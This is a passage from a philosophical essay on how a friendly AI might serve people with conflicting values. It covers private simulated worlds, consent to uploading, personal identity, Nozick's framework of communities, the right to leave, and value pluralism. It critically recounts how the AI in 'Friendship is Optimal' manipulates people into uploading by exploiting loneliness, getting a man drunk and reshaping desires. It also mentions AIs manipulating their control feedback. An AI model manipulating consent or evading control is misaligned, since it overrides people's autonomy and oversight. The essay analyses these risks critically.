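Infants are a harder case because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult. Yudkowsky pointed out that the plan for it to grow up comes from its genes and parents, not from its own psychology. An AI that extended only the infant's own wishes might turn it into a kind of super-infant, which would have great powers but never become a human adult. Yudkowsky thought this would be "following philosophy off a cliff", though he allowed that a much later civilisation might see nothing wrong with it. He also suggested that humanity might require such minds to develop to some point before choosing for themselves, as a six-year-old has to reach eighteen.

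People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease may similarly not want what everyone else would call rescue. Suppose the potter's father no longer recognises her and is happy sorting buttons. A world built on his present wishes would let him go on sorting them, while one built on his wishes at fifty would begin by repairing his memory. Written instructions from when he was fifty would help, but somebody would still have to decide that they override his present wishes. With an infant, there are no earlier instructions to consult.

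These cases support Yudkowsky, but the asymmetry is weaker than the image of a hatch suggests. If people in private worlds can message one another, they can set up a common process by unanimous agreement, though unanimity is difficult. If each of the 100 villagers independently has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and for billions of people it is practically zero. But those who are willing could go ahead without the others. They could not bind anyone who refused, which a libertarian like Rovner would consider the main attraction of starting with individuals.

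This reply doesn't help the infant, who can't agree or refuse. If the rules leave somebody out, that person also has no say in correcting them. The designers could add a procedure for amending the rules, but then they would be starting with a collective process after all.

Moving from a collective process to private worlds may also be harder than Yudkowsky implies. The majority would have to give up its power over everybody else, and it may not want to. Even a willing majority should hesitate, by Yudkowsky's own reasoning, because a vote to move into private worlds for good could not be reversed. He said he would have favoured an individual start if that had been the reversible option. But a collective start is reversible only if it includes a rule that nobody may lose their say.

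### Consent in "Friendship is Optimal"

The value of a choice to enter a private world depends on the quality of the consent behind it. In Iceman's story "Friendship is Optimal" (2012), an AI runs an online game set in the world of the cartoon *My Little Pony*. The AI's makers gave it the goal of satisfying everyone's values "through friendship and ponies". It finds a way to upload players permanently, which destroys their bodies, and gives each a part of the pony world designed to suit them.

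According to TV Tropes, a wiki that catalogues plots, the AI may not upload anyone without verbal or written consent, but the consent doesn't have to be informed. It persuades David, who is lonely, by playing on his lack of success with women. It gets Lars drunk, apparently by injecting him with alcohol, to make him easier to manipulate. It seldom lies, because people would stop trusting it, but it chooses carefully which truths to mention.

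A fan's note on TV Tropes points out that the AI can also keep asking after every refusal, and that a single yes counts even if the person says it in anger. Suppose somebody is so reluctant that each request has a 1 per cent chance of success. After 100 requests, the chance that she has agreed at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. After 500, it is over 99 per cent. So her eventual yes is very weak evidence that she wants to go.

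Better rules would make her consent more meaningful. She should be sober, a refusal should hold for about a decade, and she should hear the case against uploading from an advocate as capable as the AI. A trial visit that left her body intact would also help, if she remembered she could come home. But even an honest, patient persuader might be able to lead her to either answer by choosing the order of its arguments. If so, her consent is weak evidence of what she wanted before the conversation, though it still makes her more than a passive victim.

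Other people's choices also put pressure on her. As people with essential but unsatisfying jobs leave for the pony world, the real world breaks down and staying becomes steadily less attractive, so the AI never has to threaten those who remain.

The AI may change a person's mind only if the person asks for the change and really wants it. After his upload, Lars spends a miserable month as a pony, then learns that the AI could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed it. He asks why it hadn't arranged for him to want the alteration, and the AI stares at him until he realises that it just has. By the end of the month, he meets both conditions. Requiring consent to every change is therefore a weak protection against an AI that also controls the circumstances in which people consent.

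Iceman wrote in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) that no existing AI resembled the one in his story, which pursues a single goal that its makers gave it. But the problem with consent would arise with any persuader, whatever its design, that was much more skilful than the person it was talking to and cared which answer it got.

### Who wakes up after an upload

In *MLP*, an essay about the cartoon and its fans, Gwern reports that readers split about evenly over whether the story describes a utopia or a horrifying dystopia. They disagree partly about whether the people who agreed to upload are the ones who enjoy the result.

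On a bodily view of identity, a person doesn't survive uploading. The philosopher Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is a living human organism and lasts only as long as the organism does. On this view, uploading kills Lars, and the pony who remembers his life is somebody new. Bernard Williams gave a reason to take the body seriously in "The Self and the Future" (1970). If a man tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, you won't be less afraid if he adds that he will first replace your memories with someone else's. The usual objection is that most people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would go with it and leave the rest of the organism behind.

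Psychological views go back to John Locke, who imagined a prince's consciousness entering a cobbler's body and thought the result would be the same person as the prince. In modern versions, you survive if overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character connect you to a later person. A faithful upload continues these chains, so Lars survives, though some versions also require his brain to keep supporting them.

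Copying causes trouble for psychological views. If the AI runs Lars's file twice, both ponies continue his mind equally well, but they are two people, so they can't both be him. Defenders often reply that he survives only if there is exactly one copy. His survival would then depend on whether the AI has made another copy in a galaxy he will never see.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection, whatever its cause, rather than identity. Lars can have this connection with two pony copies as well as with one. On Parfit's view, being copied twice is about as good as ordinary survival, and losing the body is not a strong reason to refuse an upload.

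The potter might not know which view to believe. Suppose she can expect 40 more good years in her body or 1,000 as an upload. Uploading then gives her more expected good years if the upload has more than a 4 per cent chance of being her. If the AI offers her a million years, any chance above 1 in 25,000 is enough. An AI that wanted her to upload could overcome almost any doubt by offering more years, which is a good reason not to decide by this calculation alone. The choice is much easier for the dying, who have little to lose and make up many of the first uploads in the story.

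### When slow changes add up

A private world could also change its occupant without any upload. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) points out that a person's values partly emerge from her relationship with an AI. In Yampolskiy's scheme, the world adapts to the potter as she adapts to it, so it could fit her perfectly every day and still leave her with values she would once have hated.

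On a bodily view, the potter remains the same person however her values change. On psychological views, her survival depends on how gradual the change is. Suppose that each year she loses 5 per cent of her remaining psychological connections to her present self. She keeps 95 per cent after one year, 49 per cent after 14 years and less than 8 per cent after 50. Each year closely resembles the last, so the chain of connections is unbroken and she survives. If the AI made the same changes overnight, the chain would break and somebody else would wake up. It seems strange that her survival should depend on the speed of the change when the woman at the end is the same either way.

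Parfit could avoid this result because he thought the number of direct connections matters as well as the chain. He imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. The young man fears he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to think of him as gone if he ever changes his mind, and never to revoke the document for the older man. On Parfit's view, she could reasonably feel that her loyalty belonged to the man she married.

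This gives one way to separate what is good for the potter from what is good for a successor. On the bodily view, any benefit to her living body is a benefit to her, so a contented old age counts fully even if she has forgotten her craft. The same is true on a psychological view that requires only an unbroken chain of psychological connections. On Parfit's view, she may reasonably care less about a later self who is less connected to her. If that woman enjoys 100 units of happiness and the remaining connection is 8 per cent, the potter may count it as 8. The other 92 are still good for somebody, but the AI can't offer them to the potter as full compensation for what she gives up now.

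Ordinary life also changes people, and few of us think it has turned our grandparents into different people. The theories of identity don't distinguish a potter who gradually loses interest in clay from one whose AI has steered her away from it. She may survive in both cases, but in the second she has a complaint, because the AI has directed her life. Autonomy therefore needs its own protection, even from changes that no theory of identity would count as a death.

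### The whole world on condition of being alone

For a hedonist, a private world is friendly if the occupant is conscious, happy and still herself. On the desire account, it can satisfy the potter's wishes about her own surroundings, but not her wish for real customers. Someone who wants only a quiet valley and a piano may get both.

An objective-list theorist would assess each good separately. A mathematical proof is just as valid inside a simulation, and learning the piano takes just as much practice. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in "The Virtual and the Real" (2017) that virtual objects are real digital objects, so perhaps the potter really makes something, although it isn't a clay pot. Even if Chalmers is right about pots, a virtual neighbour may not be a friend. Somebody who has forgotten the outside world is also mistaken about where she lives, who she has met and what happened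 to her family.

Perfectionists would worry about the undo button. Facing a danger takes little courage if you can cancel it, and a promise means little if you can reverse the day you broke it. Users who had forgotten about the button might still show courage, but only because they were deceived. Aristotle makes a more basic objection in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he argues that "no one would choose the whole world on condition of being alone", because human beings are made to live with others. Someone in a private universe populated by zombies would be in very nearly that position.

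If the other inhabitants are conscious, the occupant isn't alone and could have children, friends and duties among them. Someone who holds the communal view of the *Mencius* might accept this as a real community, but would notice that the AI has arranged everyone's character around one person's wishes. Affection between parent and child is different if the child exists to suit the parent. A believer who accepts the Vatican's account could still pray in such a world, and would have neighbours to love if the inhabitants were conscious. But she might wonder whether she had abandoned the neighbours she already had.

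The potter could keep those neighbours by inviting them into her universe. They would have to want to come and could go home whenever they liked. While they stayed, some would want free pots, so the villagers would argue about her trade again.

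## Many communities and a right to leave

The villagers could also end the quarrel over free pots by moving apart in the real world. People who want the AI to do everything could live in one settlement and people who want to keep their trades in another, and anybody could move later. Everyone would have real neighbours, which isn't guaranteed in private simulated worlds, and the villagers wouldn't have to settle what the good life is first. Robert Nozick worked out the best-known version of this idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which also contains his experience machine thought experiment.

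### Nozick's imagined worlds

Nozick asks you to imagine any world you would like to live in, including its people. Those people can then do the same. If they prefer worlds of their own, they leave, and you have to decide whether yours is still worth living in without them. Nozick calls a world that everyone is free to leave an "association", and one that stops some of its inhabitants from leaving an "east-berlin". An association is stable if no member can imagine another that he would rather join and that he thinks would last.

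You could not make yourself an absolute monarch in a stable association, because your subjects would move to a world just like yours without you in it. More generally, a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off by themselves. Game theorists call the set of outcomes that pass this test the core.

The test makes it hard to share costs. If ten villagers split the cost of health care equally, and five need care worth 20 a year while five need care worth 100, each pays 60. The healthy five would pay only 20 each in their own association, so they leave, and the other five have to pay 100 each. The arrangement lasts only if the healthy members believe in sharing. Nozick allowed for associations whose members unanimously accept a principle such as equal division.

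Without such a principle, he argued, people get what they add. If a world of ten people produces 100 units and would produce 88 without the potter, she adds 12. The others won't give her more than 12, since they would then be better off without her. If they give her 9, another world will offer her 10, and the bidding continues until she gets nearly 12.

This result is bad for people who add little, and a powerful AI could put nearly everyone in that position. Once the AI makes the pots, the potter adds nothing to output, and no association has an economic reason to bid for her. Nozick softened the result by pointing out that a person may gain a great deal from living among others without making them worse off. A village that likes the potter's company would therefore admit her, but it might not pay for her medicine.

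Nozick called his arguments intuitive and did not prove that stable associations exist. In one of his examples, a community of *n* people produces *n*² units and shares them equally, so each person gets *n*. People therefore always have a reason to move to a larger community, and no community is ever stable.

Nozick also had to stop people from cheating by imagining inhabitants who would never leave, such as slaves who want only to serve them. He therefore ruled out describing people in a way that, as far as you know, guarantees they will want to stay. An AI that runs a community is in much the same position as the person imagining the world, because it may know exactly which upbringing makes people content there. Nozick excluded only known effects, reasoning that nobody can exploit an effect they don't know about. The rule would have to be stricter for an AI, because in simulations by Mitelut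 and colleagues, tiny nudges narrowed a person's choices even though the AI wasn't trying to narrow them.

### From the model to real places

*Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out that leaving a world and creating a new one take no effort or resources in the model. In reality, both take a lot. Nozick's real-world version, which he called the framework, is a society of many communities that people can enter if the members admit them, leave if they wish, and try to reshape.

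Nozick listed four ways the framework falls short of the model. We can't create the companions we would like, so there may not be enough people for the community we want. Communities interfere with each other. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes money and effort. Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He added that if we can't meet all the conditions of an ideal, meeting most of them may be worse than meeting few. For example, a right to move might do more harm than good where people have no reliable information and swindlers run half the settlements.

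He argued for the framework partly on the grounds that people differ. He listed dozens of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Hugh Hefner, and asked whether any one society would be best for them all. Even people who care about the same things weigh them differently, so a range of communities will suit more of them than a single compromise would.

Another of his arguments works even if one kind of society is best for everyone, because people would still have to find out what that society is like. With a *design device*, they work out the best society and then build it. With a *filter device*, they try many societies and eliminate the failures. In the framework, people leave or change the communities they dislike and copy those they like, so later attempts start from better examples. Nozick insisted that people must try ideas in practice, not just simulate them on a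 computer. By that standard, coherent extrapolated volition relies too heavily on design, though its designer would be far more capable than any he had in mind.

This filter removes the communities people leave, which may not be the ones that are bad for them. Nobody would leave a settlement of people in experience machines, or the pony world of "Friendship is Optimal". A low departure rate is evidence of a good community only if its members are still able to want to leave.

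Communities within the framework need not be liberal. They may ban books, restrict sex or require members to share all their income for as long as they stay. Nozick thought a small community could impose rules that a nation could not, because its members have to see each other's behaviour every day. He admitted that "if you don't like it, leave" is a weaker answer than "if you don't like it, don't join", since a person who has made friends and settled there finds it hard to go. His remedy was to let people who join a community require, by contract, that it compensate them if it later changes its character. They can spend the money on moving.

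This would work for a new settlement but not for the village. The villagers were born there and never signed anything, and the AI has changed it into a place that the ten who want no AI would not have joined. Nozick also opposed requiring people to receive information or wait before joining a new community, because he thought such rules were paternalistic. But if a superhuman persuader is recruiting for one of these communities, a waiting period seems a small burden to impose so that people can consider their choice.

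### Islands and patches

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes this argument as Nozick's utopian route to the minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force and fraud and enforce their contracts. Alexander (2014), in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, wrote that he had arrived at a similar utopia from liberal principles while inventing a role-playing game. He wrote that Nozick had presented it as the culmination of libertarian principles, and the blogger Mencius Moldbug as the culmination of conservative ones.

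*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* begins with old cultures that told people what work to do and whom to marry, and the liberalism that replaced them, which lets people do as they like if they harm nobody. In Alexander's archipelago, people who want a strict culture can have one again. Groups settle different islands and make their own laws. A central government, UniGov, collects taxes from everyone, prevents wars, deals with pollution and other harms that cross the water, and makes sure children learn about the other islands. In Moldbug's version, companies own the territories and residents have no vote, so leaving is their only protection.

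These traditions agree less than they seem to, because they differ on how much the central power should do. According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, an essay that defends Nozick, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies that the framework is equivalent to the minimal state. UniGov gives us a reason to agree with him, because a government that inspects schools on every island, so that each child has a real chance to leave, does considerably more than protect people from force and fraud.

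A recent proposal about AI relies on having many communities but much less on people being able to leave them. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that people with enough time and information would agree about ethics. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can drop and still get a consistent geometry. Their title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt of many colours rather than to seeing some deep truth more clearly.

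Leibo and colleagues think societies stay together because people have courts, legislatures, manners and habits of compromise. Traffic laws let strangers with different destinations share a road, and a losing party can accept a judge's ruling without agreeing with it. So they want AI systems that take account of the setting they work in, follow norms that each community can adjust, and keep learning from approval and disapproval. They would spread authority over these systems among users, developers, platforms and regulators. They think the main danger is that one person, group or AI becomes strong enough to dominate everyone else, so they put more hope in institutions that divide power than in perfecting the motives of any single AI.

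As evidence that disagreement will last, they point out that education and more information have not removed it. This is a good reason to plan for disagreement, although nobody has yet tried the very long reflection that people who expect views to converge have in mind. A more serious problem is that they mostly judge social arrangements by whether those arrangements prevent destructive conflict, and they accept that coercion and inertia can keep a society stable as well as consent can. A village that forced its potter to accept her neighbours' norms might be perfectly stable, but she would still want to be able to leave.

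### What makes an exit option real

A person has a real option to leave only if several things are true.

1. She knows that other ways of living exist and roughly what they are like.
2. She can form the wish to leave, which takes some education and independence, and nobody has shaped her desires to prevent it.
3. She can afford the cost in money, property, skills and relationships.
4. She has somewhere acceptable to go.
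5. The people she leaves can't follow her, fetch her back or punish her.

The third condition often fails in groups that own everything in common. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men whom a Hutterite colony had expelled for changing their religion had no claim to a share of its property, so they left with almost nothing after years of work. The fifth condition failed for many Americans who escaped from slavery into free states, because an 1850 law let slaveholders pursue them there and required officials to help.

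The ten villagers who want no AI already meet the first two conditions. They know what life with the AI is like and they want to leave it. But they lack land, medicine and defence.

The ten can become unable to afford their land without anyone evicting them. If their fields produce 100 units of food a year by hand and would produce 1,000 under the AI, a land tax of 10 per cent of the possible yield would take their whole harvest. They therefore need an exemption, or land whose tax doesn't depend on what the AI could do with it. Nozick would be little help to them, because he held that if nearly everyone prefers one kind of community, anyone who prefers another kind has to conform, and nobody violates his rights by declining to help him live differently. The ten could appeal instead to another part of Nozick's theory, which forbids people to take unowned resources in a way that leaves others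 worse off.

The ten are too few to keep a human surgeon in practice. At the rates in the earlier surgery example, that takes about 63 people, so they would have to share her with six more groups of their size. They could also use the AI's clinic in emergencies, much as the Amish, who avoid owning cars, hire drivers to take them to modern hospitals. Some of the ten would regard this as a sensible compromise, while others would think it defeated the purpose of leaving. All of them would benefit when the AI stopped an epidemic nearby, whether or not they wanted its help.

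Defence is harder to arrange, because ten farmers couldn't resist even one raider with a capable AI. The village's AI could guard the boundary from outside, and it would also have to keep its machines, advertising and polluted water out. The farmers could then go years without seeing any sign of it. But they would still be living under its power, so a republican like Pettit would say it dominates them.

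So the ten can have a life with no AI in it, but only for as long as the AI and their neighbours keep supporting it. This may be enough for a villager who wants quiet and hard work, but it won't satisfy one who left because she didn't want a machine to have power over her.

### Children and dissenters

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas gave the strongest defence of leaving closed groups alone. He thinks people's most basic interest is in living as their consciences require, so the state should let groups run themselves, even harshly, provided that members may leave and a wider society will take them in. He thinks people can be free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by doing so. He also thinks nobody wrongs a Muslim woman in a Malaysian fishing village, who has never considered any other life, by letting her continue the life she has.

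The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied to this kind of argument in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002). Many traditional groups give girls less schooling than boys, marry them young, and teach them that a good woman obeys. The people with the most reason to leave are therefore the least able to. Okin also objected that a woman who leaves may lose her family, her language and her religion. She may want to stay and be treated as an equal, and a right to leave doesn't give her that.

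Okin seems right about what a real choice requires. If members' willingness to stay is what justifies a group's rules, it can't justify much for someone who never had the means to leave. But Kukathas has good reason to distrust the remedy. Governments in Canada and Australia took indigenous children from their families, supposedly to give them better lives, and did terrible harm. An AI confident that it knew what was good for children could do the same far more thoroughly.

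A community could protect its children's ability to leave while changing little else about how it lives. Every child could learn to read, meet adults from elsewhere, and have some private way to ask for help. At eighteen, each could claim enough money to live on for a year, whether they stayed or left. Some groups would object even to this. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice Douglas objected that the court had heard from only one of the children.

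Nozick left this problem open. He wrote that children must learn about the range of alternatives, but that parents might not want theirs to hear about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. The ten villagers might similarly object if the AI sent each of their children a charming private tutor, because that would bring what they moved away from into every house. Human visitors could tell the children about life in the village instead, and older children could spend some months there. The AI would have to be as dull as possible during their stay, since it could probably delight a fifteen-year-old if it tried.

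### Harm, cruelty and people who are needed

Some harms cross borders. The framework can deal with a polluted river through an ordinary court, but a community that builds a dangerous AI is harder to deal with. If 200 communities each have a one in a thousand chance per year of building an AI that destroys everybody, the chance that at least one of them does it in a given year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. Moving to another community would protect no one. The communities would therefore need a common rule about which AIs anyone may build, and somebody would have to enforce it inside all of them. This would greatly limit their freedom to experiment with AI, the issue over which the villagers split up.

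People also make moral claims on members of other communities. Leibo and colleagues mention the religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and environmental groups that seek laws binding on people with other priorities. They think a healthy society has to find ways to handle such claims because it can't reject them all. Nozick, who was less accommodating, divided utopians into those who would force their pattern on everybody, those who hope to persuade everybody, and those who only want their pattern to exist somewhere. His framework suits the second and third groups, and he was content to disappoint the first. He argued that people far away who live differently have not harmed you, even if their way of life upsets you.

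That is a fair answer to a man who can't bear his neighbours' religion, but it fails when the practice has a victim. Someone who objects to bullfighting in another community is objecting on behalf of the bull, which can't leave. The right to leave protects only those who have it under the framework. Nozick gave it to "rational" creatures, by which he meant beings with the full rights of humans, and he declined to say what qualifies a being for those rights. For digital minds, this could be the most important question. If a simulated woman has the right to leave, her owner can't lawfully keep her running for his amusement, and somebody must supply a computer for her to move to. If she doesn't have it, a community may treat her however it likes. Communities can't each decide who has the right, because a cruel one would decide that she doesn't.

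A community can also lose something valuable when too many people leave. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an institution declines, the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the institution loses their complaints as well as their business. If the thirty who want to keep their trades moved away, the village would lose its potter and its carpenter, as well as the people most likely to object as the other villagers handed more decisions to the AI.

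A charge for leaving would discourage this but could also trap people. Nozick gave the example of somebody whose community pays for his education because he has agreed to use it there. If the training cost 30 units and he has repaid 20 through his work, it seems fair to ask for the other 10, but 200 would be a ransom. A charge also can't replace the potter, so a village that needs her would do better to give her a reason to stay.

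### Who enforces the right

People may leave any community in the framework, but not the authority that enforces their right to leave. In Nozick's account, that authority prevents invasions, settles disputes and protects departures. He said little about how to control it because he had nothing to add to the standard literature on checks and balances. That literature is about human officials, and an AI that doesn't need people's cooperation would require other limits.

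The enforcer should be allowed to act only when somebody blocks a departure, one community attacks another, or serious harm crosses a border. It should not enter a community merely to improve it. It should also have no influence over where people go, because by recommending communities it could fill some and empty others without using force. People should instead get their information from several sources that can check one another.

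The enforcer should not own the land, the power stations or the seed, because people who left a community would then have to ask the enforcer for the means to live. Human courts drawn from different communities should be able to hear complaints about its decisions and reverse them, and should have enough independent expertise to understand those decisions. People should be able to amend the enforcer's rules or replace it altogether. But no majority should be able to remove a minority's right to leave, because the ten would then depend on the ninety's goodwill again.

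These limits conflict with the enforcer's job. To free someone from a community that has a powerful AI, the enforcer has to be stronger than that AI, and then it may be too strong for any court to control. Leibo and colleagues would divide authority among several centers. They also propose designing decentralized mechanisms that get stronger under attack, for when AIs become able to manipulate the feedback meant to control them. That would be ideal, but they don't explain how to do it. Until somebody does, it seems safer to limit how powerful any community's AI may become, so that a fairly weak enforcer is enough.

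Nozick thought the framework should be permanently voluntary, but also believed a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. He noted that if every adult signed away the right to leave, the framework would stop operating until the next generation came of age. A skilled persuader could perhaps bring that about very quickly. The enforcer should therefore refuse to uphold permanent waivers, but let people promise to stay for a few years at a time.

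### Communities of very unequal power

The framework seems most attractive when the communities are roughly equal, but AI could make them extremely unequal. *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, an online essay about the futures that AI researchers are working towards, points out that people who let their AIs make fast decisions without supervision will have an advantage over people who don't, and will end up controlling more of the resources. Suppose the ten start with a tenth of the village's wealth, and their wealth stays the same while everyone else's doubles every year. After ten years, the others will have 1,024 times what they began with, and the ten will own about 0.01 per cent of the total.

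Their fields still feed them, so they can still escape by leaving. But where AI does the work, threatening to leave, like going on strike, no longer changes anything. The same essay suggests that autonomous AIs might grant humans "some protected space", and it compares our position with that of infants, retired people and pets, who can live well because others care about them. The ability to leave would then depend on the AIs' kindness, even though people hoped it would free them from relying on that kindness.

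Moving to a more capable community raises different difficulties. If a farmer's daughter wants to join people who have enlarged their minds with machines, she may have to alter her own mind before she can follow their conversations. On some views of identity, a large enough change would make her a different person. She also can't properly judge the new life beforehand, and after the change she may be unable to want to return to the farm. A trial period helps only if she can undo the alteration and would still be willing to.

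Distance could have a similar effect. The nearest star after the Sun is a little over four light years away, so news from a settlement there would take about four years to reach Earth. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to get there. An emigrant would therefore choose a community from reports that would be 46 years out of date when she landed. If life there changed as fast as it might in a society with superintelligence, she could hardly know what she was choosing.

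The right to leave can still be meaningful when communities are very unequal, but mainly for people who want to move to a simpler life or stay in one, and only if the stronger communities allow enough room for that life.

### A safeguard against being wrong

John Locke described a man who wakes up in a locked room with somebody he has longed to see. The man is glad to stay and doesn't know that he couldn't leave. Locke asked whether his stay is voluntary. We can ask the same about a whole village whose AI has locked the gates, if nobody has ever tried them or ever will.

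For a hedonist, the locks make no difference to anyone's life. On the desire account, they are bad for the villagers who would want the gates open. A perfectionist might think staying is more of an achievement for people who could leave, as it is for the monk. A republican would object to the locks whatever the villagers felt. So only some accounts make being able to leave part of what is good for people, and an AI that insisted on it for that reason would be favoring those accounts.

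A broader reason for a right to leave is that it protects people when the AI is wrong about what is good for them. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI is wrong about the potter, and leaving would then save her from a loss of 50 units, the option to leave is worth 5 units to her. If keeping it open means giving up 1 unit, it is worth keeping. On this reasoning, the option should lose value as the AI improves. At a one in a thousand chance of error, it would be worth only 0.05 units, less than the 1 unit given up to keep it, so preventing people from leaving would be a net gain.

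But measuring the chance of error requires deciding what counts as an error, and people who disagree about the good disagree about that too. If the AI kept everybody in perfect bliss for a century, the hedonist would say it had been right every day, and the monk would say it had always been wrong. Better forecasts can't settle this, because the two already agree about what will happen. As long as such reasonable disagreement lasts, the AI can't prove to everyone by its record that it no longer needs the safeguard.

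That is the best reason to require any friendly AI to let people leave, even if leaving is not part of a good life. But the requirement is far from enough. An AI could let people leave a village and still make life there miserable, and the potter's father, who no longer recognises his daughter, could not use a right to leave. Infants, animals and people like him depend on how the AI treats them where they are.

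## An AI built for people who keep different values

Many villagers will stay even if they are free to leave, because their friends, parents and workshops are in the village. The sixty who want their days free, the thirty who want to keep their trades and the ten who want no AI will then share one river and one clinic. An AI that serves all of them has to work for people who may never agree about how to live. The philosophers Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls both expected such disagreement to last, but for different reasons.

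### Goods that conflict

Berlin argued, most famously in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), that basic goods conflict and have no common measure. Liberty and equality are both good, but a society that wants more of one often has to accept less of the other, and no fact determines how much liberty a given amount of equality is worth. Goods can also conflict within one life. Suppose the potter's father needs constant care, and she has to choose between caring for him and keeping her workshop. On Berlin's view, she could know everything, reason perfectly and still lose something important whichever she chose.

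The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes pluralism from the weaker claim, which nearly everyone accepts, that many different things are good. A monist can agree that friendship, music and food are all good, but she thinks they are good because each contains some amount of a single basic value, such as pleasure. A pluralist denies that there is a single basic value.

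Pluralists appeal to regret. If you choose £10 over £5, you have no reason to miss the £5. But the potter could be sure she was right to look after her father and still reasonably miss her workshop, which would be strange if the two lives differed only in how much of the same value they contained. Pluralists also point to choices that small improvements don't settle. If the two lives were exactly equal in value, a slightly better kiln should settle the choice, as a gram tips a balanced pair of scales. If it doesn't, the lives weren't equal, even though neither seemed better.

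Monists have good replies. The potter may be unsure which life is better. Someone who can only guess the weight of two boxes to the nearest kilo won't change her mind about which is heavier when a gram is added to one. A hedonist can also explain regret. A person who skips a concert for a more enjoyable dinner may still miss the music, because we get attached to particular pleasures rather than to pleasure in general. And a monist can advise people to treat friendship and music as separate goods, because those who calculate all the time tend to enjoy themselves less.

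So regret and hesitation don't prove pluralism, but monists still have to show that their one value is a single thing. The pleasure of a hot bath and the pleasure of finishing a proof may have little in common except the word. Mill, who ranked pleasures by quality, may have believed in two values and called both pleasure. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that the simpler a monist's value is, the less well it explains why choices are hard. Making the value more complex brings monism closer to pluralism.

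The main objection to pluralism is that it can't tell us what to do when goods conflict. Many conflicts are easy to resolve. A father's life, for example, matters more than one bowl, even if nobody can say exactly how much more. *Moral pluralism* (Weinstock, 1998) holds that even real moral dilemmas don't seriously threaten practical reasoning. In the hardest cases a pluralist may still have no answer, but this is a fault in the theory only if there is an answer to find. If reason permits either life, the potter has to choose, and an AI that calculated the best choice for her would be claiming false precision. It is less clear who should choose when the decision affects all 100 villagers.

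As Weinstock explains, pluralists think there are rational limits on what can count as a value. This separates them from relativists, who hold that values are right only for the people or cultures that accept them. A pluralist can say that craft and care are good for anyone, and that cruelty for fun is not good at all. But pluralism doesn't automatically support tolerance. If no general ranking of goods exists, liberty doesn't always come before order or piety, so a village elder could agree with everything Berlin said about conflict and still impose his own balance of these goods on everybody.

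### Disagreement among free people

Rawls thought that in any society where people can think freely, they will arrive at conflicting but reasonable views about how to live, because the evidence is complicated, people weigh the same considerations differently, and they have lived different lives. He called this "the fact of reasonable pluralism". His argument does not depend on how many basic values there are. It also isn't relativism, because one of the views may be true and the others false.

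The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that even if we discovered the true moral theory, we could not expect to convince everyone of it by evidence and reason alone. An AI built on that theory would therefore impose it on people who reasonably rejected it. Gabriel warns that imposing it through a powerful technology could become a form of domination.

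A hedonist has to reject Berlin's view but could accept Rawls's. She would still think that pleasure is the only good, but she would admit that she can't prove this to the monk and has no right to build a machine that makes him live by it. Rawls offers a safer basis for a shared AI because people can accept his argument without giving up their beliefs about the good life.

But his argument has two weak points. It concerns ordinary human reasoning, so it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's hope that much better reasoning would bring people's views closer together. It also assumes that it is wrong to impose even a true view on people who reasonably reject it, and a believer who thinks her neighbours' souls are at stake may disagree.

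### Three routes to fair principles

People may be able to agree on rules for a shared AI even if they keep disagreeing about the good life. Gabriel describes three ways to find such rules and thinks they can be combined.

One approach is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, Rawls's term for principles that people accept for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred, others because they see rights as a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights reduce suffering. Similarly, all 100 villagers might agree that the AI must never poison the river, including the ten who think the AI should not exist.

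Gabriel argues that letting each society follow its own consensus is not enough. Some societies support oppressive practices, decent groups with different moral views have often fought each other, and people may not be able to divide an advanced AI neatly by country, just as they have not neatly divided the internet.

The more widely people accept a principle, the less guidance it gives an AI. Many people accept rights against violence, which rule out some actions but don't give an AI a goal. Rights to food and health care would give more guidance but have less support. A review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found widespread agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but also found that people interpreted these words very differently. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America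 were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to talk of a consensus.

People could instead ask what principles they would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, another of Rawls's ideas. They imagine not knowing their place in society or what they believe, so nobody can favour her own group. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they would want some human control over it. They might also require it to benefit the worst-off most.

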